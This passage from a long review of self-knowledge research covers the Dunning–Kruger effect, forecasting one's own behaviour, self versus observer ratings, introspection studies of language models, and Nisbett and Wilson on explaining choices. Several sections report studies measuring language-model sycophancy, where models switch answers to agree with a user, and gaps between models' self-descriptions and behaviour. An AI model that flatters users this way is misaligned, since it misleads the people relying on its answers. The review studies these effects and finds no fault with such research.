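Magnus and Peresetsky studied 665 economics students in Moscow. Halfway through a statistics exam, the students predicted their grades, and they earned a bonus point if they came within three points. The average prediction was 38.6 and the average grade was 39.8, so the students did not overestimate their grades overall. But weak students tended to overestimate their grades, and strong students tended to underestimate theirs. Magnus and Peresetsky modelled each prediction as the true grade plus random error, with an adjustment for predictions that would fall outside the scale. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that the effect is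 a statistical artefact.

That conclusion is too strong. The random error estimated from the individual predictions had a standard deviation of 12.7 points, close to the real figure of 13.0, but the resulting curve did not match the data well at high grades. The curve that matched closely needed a standard deviation of 29.6, more than twice the real one. With errors of about 13 points, the bottom of the scale should hardly affect a student with a grade of 40. The ends of the scale probably contribute to overestimation among very weak students and underestimation among very strong ones, but these data don't show that they account for all of it. The model also gives every student the same amount of random error, so it assumes, without testing, that weak students have as much insight as strong ones.

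### Measuring skill on separate trials

McIntosh and colleagues tested all three claims in one experiment. They gave 151 students and graduates puzzles that asked which of two shapes completed a grid. The first 48 puzzles measured each person's skill. On the next 90, people rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their score and rank. Because skill and estimation error were measured on different puzzles, luck on one set could not create the pattern.

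Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more. The correlation between skill and overestimation was −0.57 for rank and −0.43 for score.

Less skilled people were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, as the dual-burden account predicts. Meta-d′ correlated with d′ at 0.66. But meta-d′ tends to rise with d′ even if everyone monitors their thinking equally well, and the M-ratio, which allows for this, did not correlate significantly with performance (−0.13, 95% interval −0.29 to 0.05). McIntosh and colleagues concluded that poor performers had worse information but used it as well as anyone else.

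The finding about meta-d′ is more secure than the one about the M-ratio. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio was unreliable for individuals even with 400 trials, and each person in this study had only 90. With so much noise, a real but modest relationship between skill and metacognitive efficiency could easily have gone undetected.

The poor performers were not boastful either. The worst of them had an average confidence of about 2.3 out of 4, the same as the best performers had when they were wrong. McIntosh and colleagues consider this appropriately humble. People who are nearly guessing might be expected to give ratings closer to 1, but the researchers argue that people may use 1 to mean they are sure they are wrong, so a rating near the middle would be reasonable for a guess.

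McIntosh and colleagues used path analysis to test whether poor insight causes the overestimation. This method divides a correlation into the parts that run through different intermediate variables. For estimates of rank, the part through performance was −0.68 and the part through metacognition was +0.14. The opposite signs mean that differences in metacognition slightly reduced the Dunning–Kruger effect instead of producing it. The result for estimates of score was similar.

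The figure for performance is large partly because overestimation is calculated by subtracting performance from the estimate. The result for metacognition is more informative, because that figure should be negative if the causal claim is right. The team had earlier found the same pattern when people pointed at a dot or remembered where it had been, and poor insight contributed little to the overestimation in those tasks too. Kruger and Dunning had not expected their proposed cause to produce the effect in physical tasks, so finding it there suggests a more general cause.

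These results don't conflict with Jansen and colleagues' evidence of poorer insight, because both teams found that low scorers are worse at judging their answers. But they weaken the claim that poorer insight causes low scorers to overestimate themselves. The causal claim may still hold for some tasks. A student who uses the wrong rule for the card problems has a method that feels right, and Kruger and Dunning lowered such students' estimates by teaching them a better one. Someone who can't solve a shape puzzle, however, may know that they are guessing. An experiment could test this by comparing misconceptions with ignorance in the same people.

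### Weak and strong language models

*Do Large Language Models Show Human-like Biases?* (Singh, Lamichhane and colleagues, 2024) was an early study that looked for confident errors in language models. GPT-4, Claude 2, LLaMA-2 and other models, all since superseded, rated their confidence before and after answering each of 40 questions. GPT-4's first ratings were high for all 40, although it got 15 wrong. Its ratings therefore did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but showing a Dunning–Kruger effect would require comparing weak and strong performers. Singh and colleagues described the resemblance to the effect as "not conclusively evident".

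*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and the much smaller Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. It measured overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy for each model and language. Weak models such as Mistral and Phi-3 were more overconfident than GPT-4o. Within a single model, overconfidence was greater in languages where it performed poorly, such as COBOL and Prolog, than in Python and JavaScript.

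Comparing models or languages instead of people largely avoids the problem of luck, if there are enough questions. Most languages had about 1,000, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% would typically score within 1.6 points of it. Some rarer languages had far fewer. Ceylon, for example, had 90, which makes the typical error about 5 points. The researchers could have removed this error by using half the questions to rank the languages and the other half to measure overconfidence.

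That would not correct for a shared default level of confidence. Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 85% in every language, but it gets 90% of the Python questions right and only 50% of the COBOL questions. It is overconfident by 35 points in COBOL and underconfident by 5 in Python, which is the hard–easy effect. Its confidence may still separate right answers from wrong ones equally well in both languages. Plotting weak models against strong ones has the same problem, because if every model states about the same confidence, the weakest will look the most overconfident.

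The researchers also used a second measure of confidence, which adds its own artefact. They asked each model which of two questions it was more confident of answering, turned these choices into ratings like those of chess players, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. These ratings show only how a question compares with the others, so a model's average rating could be near 0.5 whether it gets 30% or 80% of the questions right. Subtracting accuracy from that average would make the model look overconfident by 20 percentage points in the first case and underconfident by 30 in the second.

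The study also had only six models, so the researchers created more participants by giving the models different personas, rewording the prompts and sampling repeated answers from the same model. Repeated samples from one model have the same underlying skill, so the differences in their scores are mostly luck. Ranking the samples by score and subtracting those same scores from their confidence would produce a Dunning–Kruger pattern even if the model had no such bias.

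The correlations in the paper don't measure the effect it claims to show. They relate accuracy to the difference between the two kinds of confidence, not to the difference between confidence and accuracy. They are also positive, so the two kinds of confidence differ more where performance is better. The main table gives identical figures for models and for languages, including a probability of about 2 in 100 million of getting such a result by chance. A comparison of 37 languages could give that figure, but a comparison of six models could not, because even a perfect ordering of six would give a probability of 2 in 720. One set of figures was probably copied from the other by mistake. The plots may still show real overconfidence in unfamiliar languages, but they don't establish that weak models have less insight. The researchers say the cause could be purely statistical.

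An experimenter could test for insight by measuring how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within each language, then adjusting for the model's accuracy in that language. Barkan and colleagues came closer to such a test when they asked models which programming tasks they could solve. More capable models were not generally better at predicting this, which is evidence against a simple link between skill and insight, at least for predictions made before a task.

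Kruger and Dunning's training experiment would also be easier to run on a model. An experimenter could record a model's answers to Prolog questions, train one copy on Prolog and another on an unrelated language, and have both copies mark the original answers. The test should include many questions that the model originally got right, which the card problems did not. Otherwise, a copy that had only learned to mark the original answers wrong would appear to have become better at judging them.

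## Predicting one's own behaviour and describing one's own habits

People can predict a single act, estimate how often they do something, or describe a general tendency, and each kind of statement needs a different criterion. If a woman says "I'll go to the gym tomorrow," researchers can check whether she goes. If she says she goes three times a week, they can check an attendance log. If she calls herself an active person, they need a record of what she does in many situations, since an active person can still spend an evening on the sofa. Researchers who check one kind of statement against the criterion for another may find a mismatch even if she knows herself well.

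### Forecasts of generous acts

People tend to say they are more likely than their peers to do something kind. They can't be right on average, but they could be overrating themselves or underrating everyone else. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, compared people's predictions about themselves and about their peers with what people did. In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive. In another, people predicted whether they would cooperate with a partner in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports the results.

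| Act | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating | 84% | 64% | 61% |

Most of the error was in students' forecasts about themselves. At least 40% of students predicted a purchase they did not make, whereas students' forecasts for their peers were only 13 percentage points too high.

Such optimistic forecasts can still be informative. In one voting study that Dunning describes, people's forecasts correlated 0.51 with whether they voted. In the terms used for confidence judgements, the forecasts are badly calibrated but discriminate fairly well.

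The optimism also varies between cultures. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from individualist countries such as Britain gave away far fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as predicted. *Do Collectivists Know Themselves Better Than Individualists?* (2008) reports the same contrast in other situations, including one about avoiding rude behaviour. Both groups' predictions about their peers were roughly accurate.

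### Forecasts of finishing times

People are also too optimistic about acts that have little to do with kindness. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had expected to take 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by then. As with voting, the forecasts were informative despite the bias, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

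The planning fallacy is the belief that one's own project will go to plan, despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In a second study, students were on average 74% sure they would finish an academic task by the time they predicted, but they finished only 37% of these tasks by then. Students who knew in advance that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to impress the researchers is unlikely to explain the optimism.

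### Plans and past rates

Dunning and Buehler's team offer much the same explanation for these errors, which is that people predict their own behaviour from their intentions and the details of the case, and neglect how often they or others have done such things before. When Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about plans for the project and only 7% about past experience. Thinking aloud is an incomplete record, though, since the students seldom mentioned their deadlines even though their predictions closely followed them.

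An experiment by Balcetis and Dunning shows a similar neglect of circumstances. People predicted whether they would help a research assistant who had spilled a box of jigsaw pieces. They thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They expected other people to help 72% of the time when alone and 50% of the time in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% helped in a group. The predictions for others were too high, but the predicted drop was close to the actual one.

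If the planning fallacy occurs because people neglect their past experience, making them use that experience should reduce the fallacy. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students a one-hour computer assignment, due in one or two weeks, and varied what the students did before predicting when they would finish.

| Before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error in either direction | Finished by predicted time |
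|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled similar assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled them and related them to this one | 7.0 | 7.0 | 1.9 days | 60% |

Students who recalled past assignments made realistic predictions on average only when they also worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. The typical error stayed the same, because some students now predicted dates that were too late. The exercise did not help students tell which assignments would overrun. It may also have worked by making them imagine slower progress, whether or not they based it on their past.

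Past rates can also mislead. These students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this short assignment well before that, so predictions based on their record would have been too pessimistic. For generous acts, people could start from what they expect of others. Students who gave themselves the same chance of buying a daffodil as they gave their peers would have been much closer to the true rate.

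Predicting a behaviour can also change it, much as making a judgment of learning can change what a person remembers. Someone who has told a friend that she will vote has a new reason to vote. Buehler and colleagues found no sign of this effect with the computer assignment. Students who related the assignment to their past experience predicted later completion dates than the others, but did not finish significantly later.

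### Estimating how often one does something

Researchers can compare people's estimates of their phone and computer use with the devices' logs. A meta-analysis of digital media use by Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 such comparisons and found that the estimates correlated only moderately with the logs and were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about problematic use were even more weakly related to logged use, though they cover more than time spent, such as whether a person feels unable to put her phone down even if she uses it for only an hour a day.

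One explanation is memory. A woman can probably count her trips abroad last year because each was distinct, but she cannot recall every time she checked her phone. Parry and colleagues note that frequent acts that are part of daily life are especially hard to tell apart and recall. They treat a self-report of behaviour as a measure of what people believe they do.

Habits also make it harder for people to predict their own behaviour. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in everyday life*, cite earlier research in which people's intentions did not predict repeated acts well. Familiar surroundings can trigger such acts with little thought, so a person's past behaviour in a setting may be a better guide to what she will do there than her intentions are. In an experiment described in *Habits in Dual Process Models* (2023), people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema said they disliked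 stale popcorn, but ate as much of it as of fresh popcorn.

People also underrate habit when they explain their behaviour. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied helping in an online experiment with 809 adults and everyday coffee drinking among 112 American students. Habit strength predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants' explanations emphasised the inner states. A student may say she drank coffee because she was tired, although she drinks it every morning, tired or not. Such mistakes about causes can also lead to wrong predictions. If she thinks tiredness is the reason, she may expect to skip coffee after a good night's sleep.

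### When self-descriptions predict behaviour

Self-reports predict behaviour best when they concern a specific act that a person chooses deliberately. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, cite a meta-analysis in which people's intentions correlated about 0.47 with what they did, while correlations between broad personality traits and particular behaviours rarely exceed 0.20. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites Dang, King and Inzlicht, who found correlations of roughly 0 to 0.20 between questionnaires and behavioural tasks for self-control, emotional intelligence and risk preference.

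These low figures are partly the fault of the criterion. Suppose that people's descriptions of their own caution correlate 0.40 with how cautious they really are across many situations. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a single card game has a reliability of only 0.3, the formula for measurement error gives

0.40 × √(0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 0.20

Half of the relationship is lost because one game is a poor sample of how a person behaves. A language model that scores near zero on such a comparison is therefore not far below the human baseline.

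### Personality questionnaires for language models

The most widely used personality questionnaires measure the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave one of these questionnaires and another on self-regulation to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama and Qwen models. They then gave the models tasks on which people's behaviour is related to these traits. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of stereotyped associations, and moral dilemmas on which a user disagreed with the model's first answer. A model that changed its answer to agree with the user counted as sycophantic.

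Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50% by chance. The largest Qwen model was the only one clearly above chance, at 82%.

These figures are weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they look. They measure whether traits and behaviour are correlated in models as they are in people, and a model could describe its agreeableness correctly even if agreeable models were no more sycophantic than others. The analysis also looked for these correlations within each model, across 27 runs that differed in the general instructions, the randomness of the output and the random seed. This is like testing one woman 27 times and checking whether she takes more risks in the sessions where she calls herself bolder. If her boldness hardly changes, the correlation will be near zero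 however well she knows herself.

Another experiment by Han and colleagues avoids that problem by deliberately changing how models describe themselves. Instructing models to be agreeable raised their agreeableness scores sharply but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. Instructing them to show self-regulation raised their self-regulation scores without reliably changing risk-taking.

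### Asking about the act itself

The same group, Kocielnik and colleagues, then asked 11 models about the task at hand instead of broad traits. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in this particular game. They compared the answers with Big Five scores. The questionnaire and the task were sometimes in one conversation and sometimes in separate ones, so that the model could not see its earlier answers. For each task, the table gives the average correlation between behaviour and one kind of specific question. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour matched between the two arrangements.

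| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

When the researchers pooled all their specific questions about the first three behaviours, including some not shown in the table, the correlation within one conversation was 0.40, close to the human figure for intentions. But the human figure comes from comparing different people, whereas the models' correlations come from varying the conditions for each model. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing, whether in the same conversation or in separate ones. With specific questions in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation when Kocielnik and colleagues pooled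 the tasks.

For sycophancy, the questionnaire seems to have changed the behaviour. Models gave fairly similar self-reports in both arrangements (0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. For Qwen 235B the correlation was −0.96, an almost complete reversal. After a model answers questions about yielding to a user's opinion, that exchange is part of the text it continues and can act as an instruction. A forecast in the same conversation may therefore come true even if the model has no self-knowledge.

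### Wrong questions, unstable behaviour or poor self-knowledge

A mismatch between self-description and behaviour is good evidence of poor self-knowledge only if the question fits the behaviour and the behaviour is stable enough to describe. The Big Five results don't meet the first condition. Specific questions predicted honesty about confidence even across conversations, so the Big Five traits failed to predict it partly because the questionnaire was a poor fit. Sycophancy doesn't meet the second condition because the models had no steady level of it to report.

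Stereotyped associations come closest to meeting both conditions. The behaviour was almost identical in the two arrangements, and the questions were about that task, yet stronger stated intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal, by analogy with people who try to suppress a bias, so they count it as agreement with theory. But anyone who used the self-report to choose the less biased set-up would choose wrongly.

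Two further studies from 2026 suggest that better questions will not remove the gap between models' self-reports and their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used a 100-item questionnaire built around ways models actually differ, and compared the answers with 2,500 samples of open-ended writing, an average of 100 per model. Self-report and behaviour agreed on only one of the five characteristics measured, verbosity. Ratings by other language models could also agree with the self-reports while differing from those of the 151 human raters.

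*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) turned questionnaire statements into concrete scenarios, so that each model was tested in situations that matched its self-descriptions. A model that describes itself as recommending that people see the other person's side may have good reason not to when that person's view is harmful, so the researchers used data on human judgments to allow for such cases. Across 25 models, self-reports still often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. Both studies compared different models, as human studies compare different people, so they avoid the main weakness of the 27-run analysis. For broad tendencies, their results make poor self-description the more likely explanation of the mismatch, although a scenario can still bring out behaviour that the model would not show elsewhere.

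## Self and observers as judges of a person's traits and behaviour

A woman's description of herself may be inaccurate and still be more accurate than anyone else's. To test whether it is, a researcher asks her and someone who knows her to judge the same thing, such as how much she talks, and compares their answers with a criterion that neither of them supplied. Most people expect her answer to be more accurate. In *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, Vazire and Mehl (2008) asked 61 residents of Austin, Texas, about 25 everyday behaviours. The residents thought people would judge themselves more accurately than they judge others they know well on every behaviour except laughing.

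### Agreement, accuracy and the number of observers

Many studies have no independent criterion and report only how closely self-ratings agree with other people's ratings. In the studies that Connelly and Ones (2010) pooled, agreement between self-ratings and friends' ratings ranged from 0.39 for agreeableness to 0.51 for extraversion and conscientiousness. This doesn't show that either rating was accurate, because a man who keeps saying he is hopeless with money may convince both himself and his friends even if he is wrong.

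The choice of criterion can also favour either self-ratings or observers' ratings. Vazire and Mehl describe a laboratory study by Kolar and colleagues in which acquaintances' ratings correlated 0.44 with observed behaviour, against 0.28 for self-ratings. Studies that used people's own reports of their daily lives favoured self-ratings. But if someone filling in a questionnaire overlooks how often she interrupts people, she will probably leave the interruptions out of her diary too, so her two reports can agree without being accurate.

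Researchers often average several observers' ratings, which gives observers a statistical advantage. One friend may know the woman only from work and another only from parties, and averaging cancels some of their separate errors. If each of k observers' ratings correlates v with the criterion and r with the other observers' ratings, their average correlates with the criterion at

v × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × r)

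When each friend's ratings correlate 0.25 with the criterion (v) and 0.32 with another friend's ratings (r), the average of four friends' ratings correlates about 0.36 with the criterion. If self-ratings also correlate 0.25 with it, no single friend knows more than the person herself, but the four together appear to know much more. Researchers should therefore compare her with one observer to find out who knows her better, and ask several if they only want the best prediction.

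### Four days of recordings

Vazire and Mehl wanted a criterion based on ordinary life rather than ratings. They had 80 students rate how much they did various things compared with the average person, and collected 182 ratings of the students from friends, parents, partners and other informants. The students then wore a recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days. Research assistants coded the recordings, about 300 usable ones per student.

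The first column of numbers below shows how closely self-ratings agreed with informants' ratings. The other columns show how well each set of ratings correlated with the recordings.

| Behaviour | Self–informant agreement | Self | Informants' average | One friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Listening to music | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Arguing | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.09 |
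| Attending class | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Talking one-on-one | 0.10 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Average of 20 behaviours | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 |

On average, the students and their informants were equally accurate, and a single friend did almost as well. Agreement between students and informants is a poor measure of accuracy, however. For example, they largely agreed about who attended class most, but only the informants' ratings clearly predicted attendance.

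The differences on particular behaviours are less certain. Informants were significantly more accurate about attending class and talking one-on-one, and students were significantly more accurate about arguing. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such difference by chance. The recorders also picked up arguing in only 0.2% of recordings, or less than one recording per student on average.

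Students' self-ratings and informants' ratings each contained information that the other lacked. Adding either to the other explained about 4% more of the variation in behaviour on average.

However, a recorder captures only sound, so it can't show whether a student felt anxious, and it is a poor guide to her intelligence.

### Who should know what

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) proposes the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which predicts whether people or their observers will judge a given trait more accurately. People should know more than others do about traits that are hard to observe, such as anxiety, because they can feel nervous without showing it. Others should know more about traits that are strongly desirable or undesirable, such as intelligence, because people find it hard to judge themselves impartially on these.

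To test the model, Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, and had four friends and up to four strangers rate each of them. The participants also took an intelligence test, joined a group discussion and went through a stress test, which provided independent measures. *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), a news report from Vazire's university, WashU, describes results that fitted the model. People judged their own anxiety more accurately than friends or strangers did, but had difficulty judging their own intelligence and creativity. Vazire adds in a piece for the Association for Psychological Science that people's views of their own brilliance and beauty were almost unrelated to reality.

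Other research on intelligence gives less support to that half of the model. *The self–other knowledge asymmetry in cognitive intelligence, emotional intelligence, and creativity* (Neubauer, Pribil and colleagues, 2018) cites correlations of only 0.22 to 0.27 between peers' ratings and measured intelligence, compared with Freund and Kasten's average of 0.33 for self-ratings. These figures come from different studies, so they don't show that people judge their own intelligence better than peers do, but they also don't suggest that peers are generally better judges. In a project report on Grantome, a site that lists research grants, Vazire herself calls the 2010 evidence preliminary.

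Neubauer and colleagues tested six abilities in 233 14-year-olds and 215 18-year-olds, with two classmates rating each pupil. They counted ratings as accurate if they had a correlation of at least 0.2 with test scores. Among the 14-year-olds, classmates judged verbal ability accurately but the pupils themselves did not, as the model predicts. But pupils and classmates both rated numerical ability and creativity accurately, although most people would like to be good at these. At 18, pupils could judge their own spatial ability but classmates couldn't, the reverse of what the model predicts for a valued trait. Regular marks in mathematics may explain why pupils know how good they are with numbers, in which case feedback matters as well as desirability.

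The results fitted the other half of the model better. Only the pupils themselves could judge how well they managed their own emotions, which are hard for a classmate to see, although the test of this ability was rather unreliable (0.49). *Believing in one's abilities* summarises later studies by the same group and reports much the same pattern for verbal, numerical, creative and emotional abilities. *Love isn't blind* (Manis, 2022) describes a study in which romantic partners generally judged each other's abilities as accurately as people judged their own.

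### Missing information and distorted judgment

A person may misjudge herself because she lacks information that others have, such as how she sounds when she is angry. She may also have the information but misread it because she cares what it shows about her. A recording of her voice might correct the first kind of error but not the second.

MacDonald and Ross (1999) found that people in dating relationships had better information than observers but made worse forecasts. They asked students, along with the students' roommates and parents, to rate the quality of the student's relationship and predict how long it would last. The students were more optimistic and more confident than the observers, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate. Yet their ratings of quality were better than the observers' ratings at predicting whether the relationship would survive. The students' optimism could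 come from wishful thinking, or from forgetting how often student relationships end, an error similar to the planning fallacy.

Simple self-flattery explains less of the error in people's ratings of their own intelligence. Vazire found that some people rated themselves too high and others too low. Close friends and relatives often rated people more flatteringly than they rated themselves, but still rated the more intelligent people higher. The 14-year-olds who misjudged their verbal ability rated themselves 3.26 on average, almost the same as the 3.23 their classmates gave them. Leising, Locke and colleagues (2016) also found that controlling for self-enhancement did not make self-ratings of intelligence more valid.

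These results don't rule out other motives. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire points out that motives can distort self-views in many directions. If one student exaggerates his ability and another is too modest, their ratings will be inaccurate even if the average is right, so correcting only for self-flattery might not help much.

Observers' motives can also distort their ratings. Vazire told EarthSky that her group had mostly stopped collecting ratings from parents, who tend to see their own child as brilliant and charming. Parents may still be good at predicting how long a child's relationship will last, since they have less reason to flatter the boyfriend or girlfriend.

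At work, observers seem to have a clearer advantage. Connelly and Ones found that personality ratings by other people predicted job performance substantially better than self-ratings did, and added information that self-ratings lacked. Colleagues can see whether someone meets deadlines, and employees have reasons to describe themselves as conscientious. But if a supervisor's opinion is the measure of performance, part of the observers' advantage may exist because they and the supervisor know the person by the same reputation.

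### Setting one model's prediction against another's

Researchers use a similar test for privileged access in language models, comparing how well a model and another model predict the first model's output. Steyvers and Peters treat such access as the difference between metacognition and theory of mind, the ability to reason about other minds. A model that relied only on general knowledge of how models answer should have no advantage in predicting itself.

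In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found such an advantage. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character or whether the answer favoured gaining wealth, without reasoning step by step. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples of that behaviour. On sets of prompts held out from training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. In the other direction, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama 36.6% on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. When further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour (35.4%) more often than the old (21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour. But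 the advantage was tiny for GPT-3.5, and models could not predict properties of long answers, such as the name of a story's main character.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) found no such advantage in 21 open models that had no training in self-prediction. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, the researchers measured which sentence a model gave the higher probability and separately asked it which was better English. A model's answers should match its own probabilities better than an unrelated model's, simply because it resembles itself most. The researchers therefore included near-identical models, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting point. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but being the same model made no detectable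 further difference. However, the questions were about English, so a model could answer them correctly without consulting its own probabilities.

The two studies are compatible, since Binder and colleagues' models also predicted themselves poorly before training, when GPT-4o's accuracy was only 32.6%. Training may have taught the models to use information about themselves that they would not otherwise report. Song and colleagues raise the alternative possibility that the second model did worse because it was a different kind of model, not because it lacked access to the first model's internal state.

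Later studies have used questions that are more clearly about the model, such as questions about its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposed a lightweight definition of introspection that does not require privileged access. In reply, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether models could tell if their own text came from a high or low temperature. They did no better than a random baseline or another model judging the same text. A model that did succeed might simply recognise that strange sentences usually come from high temperatures, as any reader could.

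An experimenter can avoid this problem by altering a model's internal activity directly, since an observer who sees only the text cannot see the change. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), credit a 2025 experiment by Lindsey with demonstrating privileged access, but conclude that the ability does not extend to the content of the change. A model may detect that something is unusual without being able to identify it, which is much less than people mean by knowing what they are thinking.

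### What a close acquaintance of a model would be

A friend knows someone from a sample of that person's behaviour, usually seen over years and in only a few settings. A second model trained on the first model's outputs also learns from a sample, but the experimenter controls its size. The experimenter can therefore test whether the observer predicts less accurately only because it has seen too little of the target's behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour hardly improved beyond 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%, well below Llama's 48.5% accuracy in predicting its own.

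Human studies rarely have this control, because a person and her friend have seen different things and have different motives. In a closer human equivalent, a woman and a stranger would both see the same record of her past choices and predict her next ones.

For some behaviours, another model trained on a model's behaviour can predict it as well as the model itself can. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether its answers would change under pressure, for instance when a user asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Moran and Whiting also found that a consensus of models usually predicted a model's success better than the model's own judgment did.

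An observer can also resemble a model more closely than any friend resembles a person. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by internally working out the answer it would give and then reading off the property it was asked to predict. If so, a near-identical model could run much the same process and predict the first model well without access to its internal state. Training such a model on the first one's outputs would help to separate the effect of access from that of resemblance. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), which covers models' reports of signals in their own activity, likewise proposes testing for privileged access by training a different model to predict the first model's responses.

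In Binder and colleagues' experiments, a model predicts its answer in one conversation and gives the answer in another, so an exact copy with the same weights and prompt would predict it just as well, leaving no difference between self and observer. A woman can judge her anxiety better than her friends can partly because of what she is feeling at the time. The closest equivalent for a model is information in its activity during the current conversation, which a copy would lack unless it received the same text and the same internal changes.

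## Explaining one's own choices

People may know what they chose without knowing what influenced them, and they can give a plausible justification either way. A woman who has just rented a flat may tell a friend that she took it for the light. That could be true, or the light could be a good reason for taking the flat that played no part in her decision. Researchers can check which flat she took by looking at the lease, but to check what influenced her, they need an experiment or a mathematical model of many of her choices.

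### Nisbett and Wilson's argument

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling more than we can know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. They cited experiments in which people failed to mention something that had influenced them. In one, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the interviewers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about position directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

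The next premise is that a person who could observe her own decision would have noticed such a large influence. The shoppers did not notice it, so Nisbett and Wilson concluded that they could not observe the decision. Yet the shoppers readily gave reasons, such as the quality of the knit, which must then have come from some other source.

Nisbett and Wilson compared participants with outsiders to find out where people's explanations of their own choices come from. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, students read a job applicant's file and judged how likeable, sympathetic, flexible and intelligent she was. Details such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee during an interview varied between students, so the experimenters could calculate how much each one affected the judgments. The students' own estimates of these effects were accurate for intelligence but not for the other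 qualities. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed almost the same effects as the students reported.

The outsiders could not see into the students' minds, so they must have relied on general ideas about what makes someone seem likeable or clever. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the students had relied on the same ideas. On this view, people explain their own choices much as they would explain a stranger's, and they are right when the real influence is an obvious one. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts, such as what they are attending to or feeling, and denied only that people can observe how a judgment comes about.

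The students and the outsiders made the same mistakes, which is harder to explain if the students had better evidence. Agreement on the right answers would have proved little, because people can reach them from different evidence, as when one person knows it is raining from the window and another from the forecast.

### What people were asked, and when

Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that the questions were unfair. The effect of the spilled coffee is the difference between the average ratings of students who read about it and students who did not. Each student read only one version, so none could have observed this difference. A student might remember thinking about the coffee, but to say how much it changed her rating, she would have to imagine reading the other version. Smith and Miller also thought the theory was hard to refute, because Nisbett and Wilson could attribute any accurate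 report to a general idea that happened to be correct.

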